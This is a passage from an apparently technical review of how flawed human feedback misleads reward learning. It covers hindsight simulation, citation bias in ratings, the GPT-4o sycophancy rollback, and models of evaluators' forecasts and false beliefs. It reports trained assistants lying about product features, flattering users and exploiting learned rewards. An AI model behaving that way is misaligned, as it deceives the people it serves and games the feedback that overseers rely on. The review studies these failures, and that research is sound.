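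A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the shopper, the rater and the world model. It produced 10,000 comparisons for training smaller Llama models, rating some conversations as soon as they ended and others in hindsight, after a simulated outcome. When trained on immediate ratings, the 7-billion-parameter assistant reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the shoppers' true utility fell to −0.71. Since no outcome is worth less than −1, at least 71% of the shoppers must have bought something without the feature they needed. When trained on hindsight ratings, the assistant scored only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. In one example, where no television had 8K resolution, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed two did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said none did.

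Direct preference optimisation did somewhat less harm than reinforcement learning on immediate ratings, with a true utility of −0.51. This fits the idea that stronger optimisation exploits a flawed rating more, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

The raters in training were thus language models. To test the results on people, the researchers recruited 200 participants, who shopped with one of two trained assistants in ten scenarios. Participants asked about features or prices, received replies the models had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant on a five-point scale. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

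| Human study | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On the first rating, participants could hardly tell the assistants apart. The same people then lowered their rating of the first assistant by more than a point, and only their knowledge had changed. This comparison isolates missing information better than anything in Wen and colleagues' study. More time or skill would have helped little, because participants could not look at the table. Persuasion is harder to separate from missing information, since the shopper's false belief came from the assistant's own replies, which the shopper believed because they had no other source.

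The sample also provides less evidence than its size suggests. There were only ten scenarios, and in each condition ten people faced each scenario with the same prepared replies, so their scores are not really independent. People who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase would have kept its rating.

The damage may extend beyond shopping. After training only on the marketplace, the model trained with immediate feedback scored 0.50 on a set of questions about detecting made-up answers, down from 0.57, while the model trained with hindsight feedback scored 0.58. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested the same immediate-feedback models on further tasks and attributes the indifference to truth it found to training on people's immediate preferences. Because it reuses those models, it is better evidence of how they behave than of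 whether the original training result would replicate.

### Why an imperfect simulation can help

Showing people the real consequences of a response before they rate it would be slow, and for some kinds of advice dangerous. Simulating the consequences avoids both problems. The simulation will sometimes be wrong, but a hypothetical example shows why these errors need not matter much.

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and none of the three on offer is 8K. The assistant falsely claims that the cheapest one is, and the shopper, who gives the claim a probability of 0.9, buys it. If a television is worth 1 to the shopper when it is 8K and −1 when it isn't, they expect a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest assistant makes no sale, for a value of 0, so the lie gets better immediate feedback.

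Now suppose a simulator reports after the purchase whether the television has 8K, and is right with probability q whatever the assistant said. If the shopper bases the rating on that report, the lie's average score is (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q, which is below 0 whenever q is above 0.5. Even if the simulator is wrong 30% of the time, the lie averages −0.4, and honesty still scores better.

The argument depends on the simulator's errors being unrelated to the assistant's words. *RLHS* suggests leaving the conversation out of the simulator's input, because a lie that misled the shopper could otherwise distort the simulation too. Even then, a consistent bias in the simulator could skew training. If simulated buyers were always satisfied with expensive televisions, the assistant would learn to push those televisions.

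The researchers tested a weaker simulator, the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. True utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. In this market the simulator only had to determine whether a product had a listed feature, which is much easier than predicting the effects of medical or financial advice.

*RLHS* also proves a result about how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. If they see N further steps and choose by the Boltzmann formula, what they miss can shift the comparison of two outcomes by at most

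γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is again the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The bound covers how much of the future the evaluator sees, so it offers no protection against a simulator that predicts those steps badly.

### Citations as a sign of quality

Wen and colleagues' evaluators were misled by invented evidence in a laboratory task. Data from public rating sites suggest that something similar happens when people choose between models that cite sources. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on answers from models that can search the web and estimated how each kind of citation affected an answer's chance of winning. The estimated weight was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant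 effect.

These users could have opened the sources, which suggests that they lacked time or effort. But the study recorded only votes, and a long list of references may also impress someone who has time to check it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found the same tendency over three rounds of evaluation. People took dense answers and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

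Not all raters behave this way. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about the scientific literature, voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attached to the claim. They gave length a weight of 0.14, compared with 0.33 on Search Arena. The raters' expertise could explain the difference, but the questions and the format of the answers also differ. Testing whether expertise is the cause would require both groups to rate the same answers.

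Replacing people with model judges doesn't solve the problem. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four model judges with human raters and found that the judges had similar but stronger preferences for answers with diverse citations, worth 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points in win rate. The judges disagreed about the number of citations, and one heavily penalised higher counts. The judges in the study could not search for the sources, and more time to think would not have given them the information they lacked.

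These studies measure what attracts votes. They do not give an error rate, because that would require comparing each vote with a right answer, and open-ended questions often have none. Still, if irrelevant citations attract nearly as many votes as relevant ones, a model trained on such votes can improve its score by adding references that don't support its claims.

### Ratings from ChatGPT users

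In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it after users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said it believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had already said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

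Some testers noticed before the release that the model seemed slightly off. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company went ahead because of good results in A/B tests, where a small group of users tries the new version. Those tests also relied on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users reward flattery in training, they are likely to reward it in testing too, so the tests had much the same flaw as the training.

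The case is ambiguous evidence about mistaken beliefs. OpenAI changed several things at once, including memory and fresher data, and said that each may have contributed. A user who approves of flattery may have come to believe that a bad plan is good, or may just enjoy the praise without believing anything false. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but they consider feedback from hired annotators importantly different. An annotator usually has instructions and is paid to check an answer, whereas a ChatGPT user is rating a conversation about their own plans.

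OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This partly resembles hindsight feedback, because people have had time to see how the advice worked out. In the marketplace study, though, ratings fell after buyers learned that the product lacked the feature they needed. Users who never find out that the advice was wrong have no reason to change their rating, however long the company waits.

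## Evaluators who must guess what happens next

With hindsight feedback, people judge advice once they know how it turned out. Evaluators of robots and game-playing systems usually have to judge sooner, from clips of a second or two that often end before anything decisive happens. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. One ends just before the car crashes into the wall. In the other, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The scrape is the only damage in either clip, so a learner that adds up only what happened on screen would predict that people prefer the car that is about to crash. Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers will prefer the scrape.

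An evaluator can see everything in these clips but must still forecast what happens next. The forecast can go wrong because the evaluator misunderstands the environment or misjudges what the system will do.

### Four scores for an unfinished clip

The usual formula for comparisons, sigmoid(β × (score of A − score of B)), works with any score. Christiano and colleagues use the partial return, which is the reward collected within the clip:

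partial return = sum of R(sₜ, aₜ)

Here R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. Expectations about what follows the clip play no part.

Knox and colleagues score decisions instead. Let V*(s) be the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) the total from taking action a there and acting in the best possible way afterwards. The optimal advantage of an action is the difference:

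A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

score = sum of A*(sₜ, aₜ)

The best action has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. The regret model is named after a clip's regret, which is the sum of the advantages of its actions with the sign reversed. An evaluator who follows this model can recognise the best behaviour on sight, which Knox and colleagues accept is less plausible where people lack expertise. The evaluator also prefers a good decision to a lucky one, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

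Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add a forecast to the partial return and call the result the bootstrapped return:

score = sum of R(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

V(s_T) is the reward that the evaluator expects from the clip's last state onwards. It can be any estimate, including a badly mistaken one.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, keep the advantage but drop the perfect policy. Their evaluator imagines how the system will behave after training and judges each action by what that imagined policy would make of it:

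score = sum of γᵗ × Aᵇ(sₜ, aₜ)

Aᵇ is the advantage calculated for the imagined policy. The evaluator in this formula knows how the environment works and may be wrong only about the system.

The last three scores are closely related. If every action has one fixed result and there is no discounting, the advantages in a clip add up to the partial return plus the value of the last state minus the value of the starting state. The belief-based score is then the bootstrapped return minus the starting value, and it becomes the regret score if the evaluator imagines a perfect policy. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), on training evaluators to fit a choice model, uses the name "change in expected return" for a score built from these parts. The starting value cancels when both clips begin in the same state, but the clips Christiano and colleagues used generally began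 in different states.

### A risky step and a safe one

Dandekar and colleagues describe a system that must choose between a safe step, worth 0, and a risky one. After the risky step it must act again, earning 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one. The evaluator sees clips of only the first step. An evaluator who expects the system to choose the wrong action 20% of the time after the risky step will value that step at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. If the system actually chooses the wrong action 60% of the time, the step is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

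The table uses β = 1 and no discounting. For the belief-based model, the evaluator imagines that the trained system will take the risky step.

| Choice model | Score of the risky clip | Score of the safe clip | Probability of preferring the risky clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Regret | 0 | −1 | 0.73 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0.6 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Belief in the system's ability | 0 | −0.6 | 0.65 |

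None of these numbers depends on the true failure rate. An evaluator who knew that rate and took it into account would prefer the risky clip 45% of the time. The regret model is the most favourable to the risky step because a perfect system would never fail after it. The bootstrapped and belief-based models make the same prediction, so this comparison can't be used to distinguish them, although they differ in what a learner can recover.

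### Forecasts that the learner counts twice

If evaluators choose by bootstrapped return but the learner assumes partial return, as standard reward modelling does, the learner concludes from the 65% in the table that the risky step itself earns 0.6. From clips of the later action, it correctly learns that success earns 1 and failure −1. It then values the whole risky course at 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.4 and takes the risk. This total counts the hoped-for success twice, first as the evaluator's forecast and then as an outcome.

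Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that this kind of error can be complete. In their setting, rewards belong to states, and evaluators compare single steps that start from the same state. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the evaluator's value estimate, up to a constant, so the learner treats everything useful for reaching a goal as a goal in itself.

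Their main example has three states. The system starts in an ordinary state that earns 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, say 1 in 15. When an attempt succeeds, the system reaches a waypoint that earns −1, where it can stay or go on to a goal that earns, say, 20. After the goal, it returns to the starting state. A system that always moves on takes an average of 17 steps per round and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step.

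An evaluator who understands all this will correctly value the waypoint at 16.8 more than the ordinary state, since the goal is one step away. If the learner takes that value as a reward, staying at the waypoint seems to earn 16.8 per step, whereas going round through the goal seems to earn an average of only 2.1. The trained system therefore stays at the waypoint forever and earns −1 per step, the worst result possible. A much smaller error would have the same effect, since even if the learner got the other two rewards right, any reward above 1.25 for the waypoint would keep the system there.

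According to Marklund and colleagues, the danger arises when the system can rarely visit the rewarding states but can easily return to a state that is merely useful. They find the same pattern in a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, who trained systems to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, and the trained system stayed on the top rung indefinitely. But the formal result about slight errors covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to mix reward and forecast less neatly.

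Such a mixture can speed up learning by rewarding useful intermediate steps, but whether it does depends on how the forecast enters. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when evaluators choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by partial return. The learner then mistakes the optimal advantage for a reward. In the three-state example, the advantage is about −2.1 for staying at the waypoint and 0 for moving on, so the trap disappears. Marklund and colleagues report that the exact optimal advantage preserves the best policies, but that systems trained on learned approximations of it performed poorly in a set of tasks that end.

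### What people's choices depend on

Knox and colleagues tested the partial-return and regret models on people. Participants first learned to steer a delivery van on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move over ordinary road cost $1 or $2. They then compared pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting the sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

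People took account of where a clip left the van. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, their answers still correlated with how much the van's prospects changed over each clip. The regret model also predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. Most of the variation in people's answers remains unexplained.

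With large training sets, both models produced near-optimal driving. The regret model reached that level more often when data were scarce, even though the researchers had collected some of the clips to help the partial-return model. Without those clips, the partial-return model produced policies that were worse than random driving.

The experiment is evidence that forecasts affect choices. It is much weaker evidence about whose forecasts they are, because participants had just learned the rules and so had mostly correct beliefs about the environment. The bootstrapped and belief-based models also give weight to where the van ends up, so the fact that regret fits better than partial return is not evidence against either model.

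A simpler way to avoid the problem is to show evaluators the outcome. If two clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and each action has one fixed result, all four scores lead to the same choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask for comparisons of whole trajectories for this reason. In the risky-step example, 60% of the risky clips would then end in a visible failure. However, evaluators have to watch much more, and some tasks take longer than anyone can watch.

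### Recovering goals from mistaken forecasts

Marklund and Van Roy keep the short clips and have the learner estimate two functions from the answers, a reward R and a forecast V. Their Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which R comes out right even though V reflects false beliefs. It rests on two axioms:

- Some reward function describes the person's preferences between complete, endless futures, including gambles over such futures.
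- The person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They imagine every future with the same policy and the same rules of the environment, and they believe that where a clip ends has no permanent effect on how often each state occurs.

The theorem holds even if the imagined policy and rules are both wrong. Some pair of functions R and V still describes the person's choices between clips by bootstrapped return, and in any such pair R describes what the person really wants.

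The proof that such a pair exists is fairly direct. By the second axiom, comparing clips means comparing imagined futures, and the value of a future is the reward within the clip plus the reward expected from its last state onwards. The proof measures each reward relative to the average the person expects per step, so that the sum over an endless future stays finite.

Showing that no other reward function could explain the same choices takes more work. Marklund and Van Roy consider clips that end in the same state, so that the forecasts cancel. To measure a step's reward, they compare a long clip that repeats the step with an equally long clip that mixes the best and worst steps. If the person's preference switches when the best step makes up 30% of the mixture, the repeated step's reward lies 30% of the way from the worst reward to the best. This determines all the rewards up to their scale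 and an added constant, neither of which affects preferences between endless futures.

The constant can matter in a task that stops early. Knox and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses 1 for every step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to each reward turns the penalty into a bonus, so the robot earns more by avoiding the goal. Marklund and Van Roy prevent this problem by treating every future as endless, so the constant is also added after the goal is reached.

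In the risky-step example, the theorem lets a learner assign the 0.6 to the forecast and a reward of 0 to the step itself. Reinforcement learning then uses the actual system, which fails 60% of the time, so the learner values the risky course at −0.2 and chooses the safe one. This works only if evaluators also compare clips that show success and failure. If every clip stopped after the first step, the learner could infer only the sum of reward and forecast. Marklund and Van Roy stress that their approach relies on people seeing outcomes as well as actions, which is why it avoids some of the general limits on separating beliefs from values.

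They tested the method on two simulated people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believes the robot can leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so thinks every corner is close to the goal. From three-step clips, the learner recovered the same reward function for both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Answering that many for this small grid would take a person between 12 and 21 hours, at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured.

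Larger forecasts made learning slower because they hid differences in reward. Using only pairs of clips that ended in the same cell made learning faster because the forecasts then cancelled out. The simulated people followed the assumed formula exactly, so the experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether real people meet them.

Some of those assumptions are demanding. The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, so the person must have consistent preferences even between clips that could never occur, such as one where a robot takes the same step twice from the same cell, although the first step would have moved it to another. The theorem also assumes that the person's forecast depends only on the clip's last state. In practice, a clip of a car drifting across its lane also changes how people expect the car to behave. Marklund and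 Van Roy suggest a version in which clips update people's beliefs about the environment, but they do not develop it. They also leave aside evaluators who see only part of the trajectory.

### Why the regret model needs correct beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the weakness of the regret model with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot taking a single step to the left, and the other shows a longer move along the ordinary route. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot out near the treasure on the right, prefers the step to the left.

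A learner that uses the regret model and knows the real grid assumes that the person knows it too, so it can explain the person's preference for moving left only by inferring that something on the left is rewarding. If the person also approves of moving left from the leftmost cell, the trained robot will push against the wall, where it receives only the penalty for each step. With the bootstrapped model, the learner can instead attribute the preference to the person's optimistic forecast for the left end of the grid.

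This works only if people really choose by bootstrapped return. When they choose by regret, the mistaken belief affects the score of every action, and no choice of learning model removes it. Marklund and Van Roy summarise which combinations recover the right goals from unlimited data:

| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
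|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if beliefs are correct | Only if beliefs are correct | Only if beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The regret row assumes that the learner knows how the environment works. If people choose by bootstrapped return, partial return can fail even when their forecasts are accurate. Suppose one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5, but the clips showing the better action end in a state with a value of −1, and those showing the worse action end in a state with a value of 1. The better action's clips then score −0.5 and the worse action's clips score 1, so people prefer the worse action about 82% of the time. If enough comparisons have this form, the learner ranks the two actions in the wrong order.

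The bootstrapped-return assumption is therefore never worse than the alternatives in this table, because partial return is the case where every forecast is 0. However, it requires estimating a second function, which takes more data.

### Misjudging what the system can do

Even an evaluator who understands the environment perfectly may overestimate the system. Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but disastrous for a poor one, so evaluators who imagine perfect driving may teach a car that drives poorly to take it.

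They define ideal beliefs by their results. Given a fixed set of clips, the ideal beliefs are those that lead to the answers from which training produces the best policy. If a limited system can never drive perfectly, it may be better for evaluators to judge its actions with those limits in mind. The main theorem then limits the damage when an evaluator misjudges one action in one state by δ, compared with an ideal belief:

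return after the evaluator's answers ≥ return after ideal answers − δ / (1 − γ)

The theorem applies to single-step clips and evaluators who make no random errors. It also assumes that the policy can choose separately in every state and follows every answer.

With γ = 0.9 in the risky-step example, the evaluator thinks the risky step is worth 0.54, but it is actually worth −0.18. δ is 0.72 when measured against the true failure rate, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 7.2. The actual loss is only 0.18. The limit is loose because it also covers systems that face the misjudged choice at every step forever, while this system faces it once.

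The proof has a gap where it passes from beliefs to actual values. Dandekar and colleagues define δ as the difference between the evaluator's belief and the nearest ideal belief, but use it to bound the difference between the actual values of two actions. This step is valid if the ideal belief is numerically accurate. They describe it as accurate, but their definition requires only that it lead to the best answers.

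Suppose the system always fails after the risky step, the comparisons cover only the first step, and the evaluator puts the failure rate at 49%. The evaluator then values the risky step at 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and narrowly prefers it. Anyone who put the rate just above 50% would have given the ideal answer, so δ is only about 0.018. The theorem therefore limits the loss to about 0.18, but the actual loss is 0.9. Measuring δ from the step's actual value fixes the proof, but raises δ to 0.918 and the limit to 9.18.

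A corollary extends the theorem to several misjudgements by replacing δ with the largest of them. The more detailed proof in the appendix assumes that each misjudgement occurs in a different state. If an evaluator misjudges two actions in the same state, the errors can add up. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, but the evaluator values them at 0.4 and 0.5. The errors are 0.6 and 0.5, but choosing the second action loses 1, which is more than either error. For two such errors, the argument supports a limit of (δ₁ + δ₂) / (1 − γ), which can be twice what the corollary gives. The theorem still shows how a misjudgement can reduce return, but as stated it does not give a numerical guarantee.

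The harm from a misjudgement also depends on how the learner uses the answers. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if people choose by advantages calculated for any policy, even the wrong one, a learner can use those advantages as rewards and still rank policies correctly, provided that people understand the environment and the learner has enough data. In the risky-step example without discounting, the advantages are 0 for the risky step, −0.6 for the safe step, 0.4 for a later success and −1.6 for a later failure. With a 60% failure rate, the risky course totals 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 1.6 = −0.8 and the safe course totals −0.6. The safe course is ahead by 0.2, which is the correct margin, because the disappointment at a failure makes up for the earlier optimism. The policy in Dandekar and colleagues' theorem lacks this correction because it follows the answer about each step without adding up what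 comes later.

### Testing beliefs about ability in a gridworld

Dandekar and colleagues simulated the problem on a seven-by-seven grid with one goal and two cliff cells. They limited the system by making it take random actions at a fixed rate. The simulated evaluator knew the grid but could be wrong about this rate, and judged actions by the best policy possible at the rate it assumed. The researchers trained policies directly on comparisons drawn from 100 random trajectories. The table gives the average return after training.

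| Rate the evaluator believes | Actual rate 0 | Actual rate 0.1 | Actual rate 0.3 | Actual rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. But when the actual rate was 0.1, an evaluator who believed that the system never slipped got a higher return than one who knew the actual rate (3.11 against 1.47). At a rate of 0.3, the correct belief beat the belief that the system never slipped by only 0.37, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. For a limited system, the correct belief helped most clearly at 0.5, where it gained 1.09.

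The experiment only partly confirmed the researchers' expectation that results would get worse as the evaluator's belief moved further from the truth. When the system acted randomly half the time, results were worse if the evaluator believed the rate of random action was 0.1 than if they believed it was 0, although 0.1 is closer to the truth. The experiment shows that evaluators' beliefs about a system's ability can change what it learns. It gives weaker support to the idea that making those beliefs more accurate will reliably improve learning.

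### Changing people's beliefs about a car

To test whether such beliefs affect real people, Dandekar and colleagues ran a study with simulated driving videos. One group first saw a car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely. Another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one car in each pair driving faster and the other more cautiously. For example, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

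The researchers recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the attention checks. The researchers removed eight of these at random to leave 46 in each group. Each person had answered many questions, so the researchers averaged each participant's answers before comparing the groups. They used only answers that participants had marked as extremely confident.

| Groups compared | p-value after correction for multiple comparisons |
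|---|---|
| Crash video and safe video | 0.015 |
| Crash video and no video | 0.229 |
| Safe video and no video | 0.847 |

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe car, but the effect was small. If we paired people at random from the two groups, the person who saw the crash would have the stronger preference for caution in about 65% of pairs, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the study shows that two opposite videos can lead people to answer differently from each other, but not that either video changes how they would otherwise have answered.

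Restricting the analysis to confident answers may also leave out some of the people whose beliefs a video changed, because a video that makes someone doubt the car might also make them less sure of their answers. The researchers defend the restriction by arguing that low confidence on online platforms often reflects a lack of attention.

It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to beliefs. After the videos, participants wrote which skills the car still needed, and GPT-4 rated these comments for safety concerns. Comments from the group that had seen the crash received lower ratings, which suggests that the group thought less of the car. But watching a crash may also make people value safety more, and they will then choose the cautious clip even if their beliefs about the car have not changed. Asking participants how likely the car was to fail in each clip would have helped to separate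 beliefs from values.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about a system's known limitations and showing them how it behaves before they give feedback, then repeating this with the latest version during training. They warn that the examples must be representative and unfiltered, since a developer who hid failures could steer evaluators towards the answers it wanted. The advice is easy to follow because it only requires running the current policy and recording the results. They have not yet tested whether following it leads to better systems when real people provide the feedback.

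Dandekar and colleagues say evaluators should judge actions by what the system will be able to do after training, but the recordings show what it can do now. Evaluators who have watched a half-trained system fail at a risky step 60% of the time will steer it away from that step, even if further practice would have reduced the failure rate to 5% and made the step worth taking.

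## Demonstrators who are wrong about how the world works

Demonstrators act rather than judge a system, and a learner tries to work out what they wanted. But inferring what someone wants from an action requires knowing what they expected it to achieve. For example, someone who keeps pulling a door that has to be pushed wants it open, but wrongly believes that pulling will open it.

### From actions to a reward

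Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that rationalises the recorded actions, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. To do this, it needs the dynamics, which are the rules that determine which state follows an action, and a planner, which is a rule for how the demonstrator chooses an action given a reward and the dynamics. According to *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), algorithms commonly assume either a perfect planner or one that follows the Boltzmann formula. The learner guesses a reward, works out what the planner would do, compares this with the record, and adjusts the reward until the recorded actions are as probable as possible.

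Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, write out a common version:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(Q(s, a′)) over all actions a′

Q(s, a) = average of R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′) over the next states s′ given by T

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions a

R is the reward, T is the dynamics, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there. V is a smoothed version of the value of the best action. The scale of R takes the place of β.

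The demonstrator's beliefs should enter these formulas in two places. T should describe what the demonstrator thinks each action does, but most methods use the true dynamics. The state s should be the situation the demonstrator thinks they are in, but the formulas use the actual one. Someone can understand how locks work and still be wrong about whether a particular door is locked. If the learner fixes both T and s at their true values, it can only account for the demonstrator's mistakes by adjusting R, which makes the inferred reward wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports simulations in which larger mistakes about the dynamics led to larger errors in the reward.

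Assuming that the demonstrator plans perfectly is sometimes harmless. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* reports that in some simulations without random errors, this assumption worked better than learning the planner from data. The suggested reason is that biased demonstrators still reached the most rewarding place, and the learner only needed to know where that was. This reason doesn't apply to demonstrators who head for something that isn't there, because they never reach it.

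### The closed restaurant

Suppose a woman leaves her office for lunch. She walks past an open café to a restaurant ten minutes away, finds it closed, and walks back to the café. A learner has data showing that the restaurant is closed and that she has set off towards it, and it compares three explanations for her choice. The numbers in this example are invented.

- She prefers the restaurant. Its food is worth 4 more to her than the café's, and the walk there and back costs her 2.
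- She prefers the café, and the walk costs her 2.
- She prefers the café but likes walking, so the walk is worth 2 to her.

The learner starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It assumes that the probability of her setting off for the restaurant is the sigmoid of the gain she expects from going.

If she knows that the restaurant is closed, she will eat at the café whatever she does, so she gains or loses only the walk. Her gains under the three explanations are −2, −2 and 2, which give probabilities of 0.12, 0.12 and 0.88. If she believes the restaurant is open, the gain under the first explanation becomes 4 − 2 = 2, and the probability rises to 0.88. The other two stay the same, because under those explanations she would eat at the café anyway.

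Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability of the observed action under that explanation, then divides by the total. For a learner that assumes her beliefs are true, the products are 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.048 for each of the first two explanations and 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176 for the third. A learner that allows for false beliefs must also assign them probabilities. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to her believing the restaurant is open, the probability of the walk under the first explanation is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73, and the product is 0.4 × 0.73 = 0.29.

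| Explanation | Before the walk | After, if the learner assumes true beliefs | After, if the learner allows false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the restaurant | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Prefers the café | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Prefers the café and likes walking | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

The first learner observes someone walking to a restaurant and lowers its probability that she likes the food there. If it planned her lunches, it would probably send her to the café by a longer route. After a second lunch like this one, its probability that she likes walking would rise to 0.93.

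The other learner also raises its probability that she thought the restaurant was open from 0.8 to 0.89, or to 0.97 if she prefers the restaurant. Its inferences about her beliefs and preferences depend on each other, since only a person who wants the restaurant's food has a reason to care whether it is open.

### Inferring beliefs from a search

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have wrongly believed it was open, or he may have been almost certain it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try. A stronger desire can also make up for a weaker belief in the restaurant example. A woman who is certain the restaurant is open and values its food at 4 more than the café's expects to gain 4 − 2 = 2 from the walk. A woman who thinks there is an even chance it is open and values the food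 at 8 more expects the same gain, because 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2.

A longer record of someone's behaviour can help show both what they want and what they believe. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, a student looks for lunch on a campus where three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, might use two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck from his office. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the other spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he likes the Mexican truck best, although it isn't there, and that he expected to find it behind the building, since he would have had no reason to look if he had known where the trucks were.

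The model treats the student as solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which he sees only part of the state. He starts with a probability for each possible arrangement of trucks and updates it by Bayes' rule when a parking spot comes into view. He chooses steps by a Boltzmann formula, and each step subtracts 1 from his total reward. The learner lists many combinations of starting beliefs and truck values, and calculates how likely the observed path is under each.

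The researchers compared the results with the judgements of 16 people who watched the same animations. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison on 73 scenarios, again with 16 people.

| Correlation with people's judgements | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
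|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Model in which the student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |

If the model can't attribute false beliefs to people, it also estimates their desires less accurately, which matters more for value learning than its failure to predict beliefs. The evidence for the full model's belief estimates is weaker. In 2017, a simple rule based on the direction of movement predicted people's judgements about beliefs almost as well as the full model did (0.77), though it did worse on desires (0.62).

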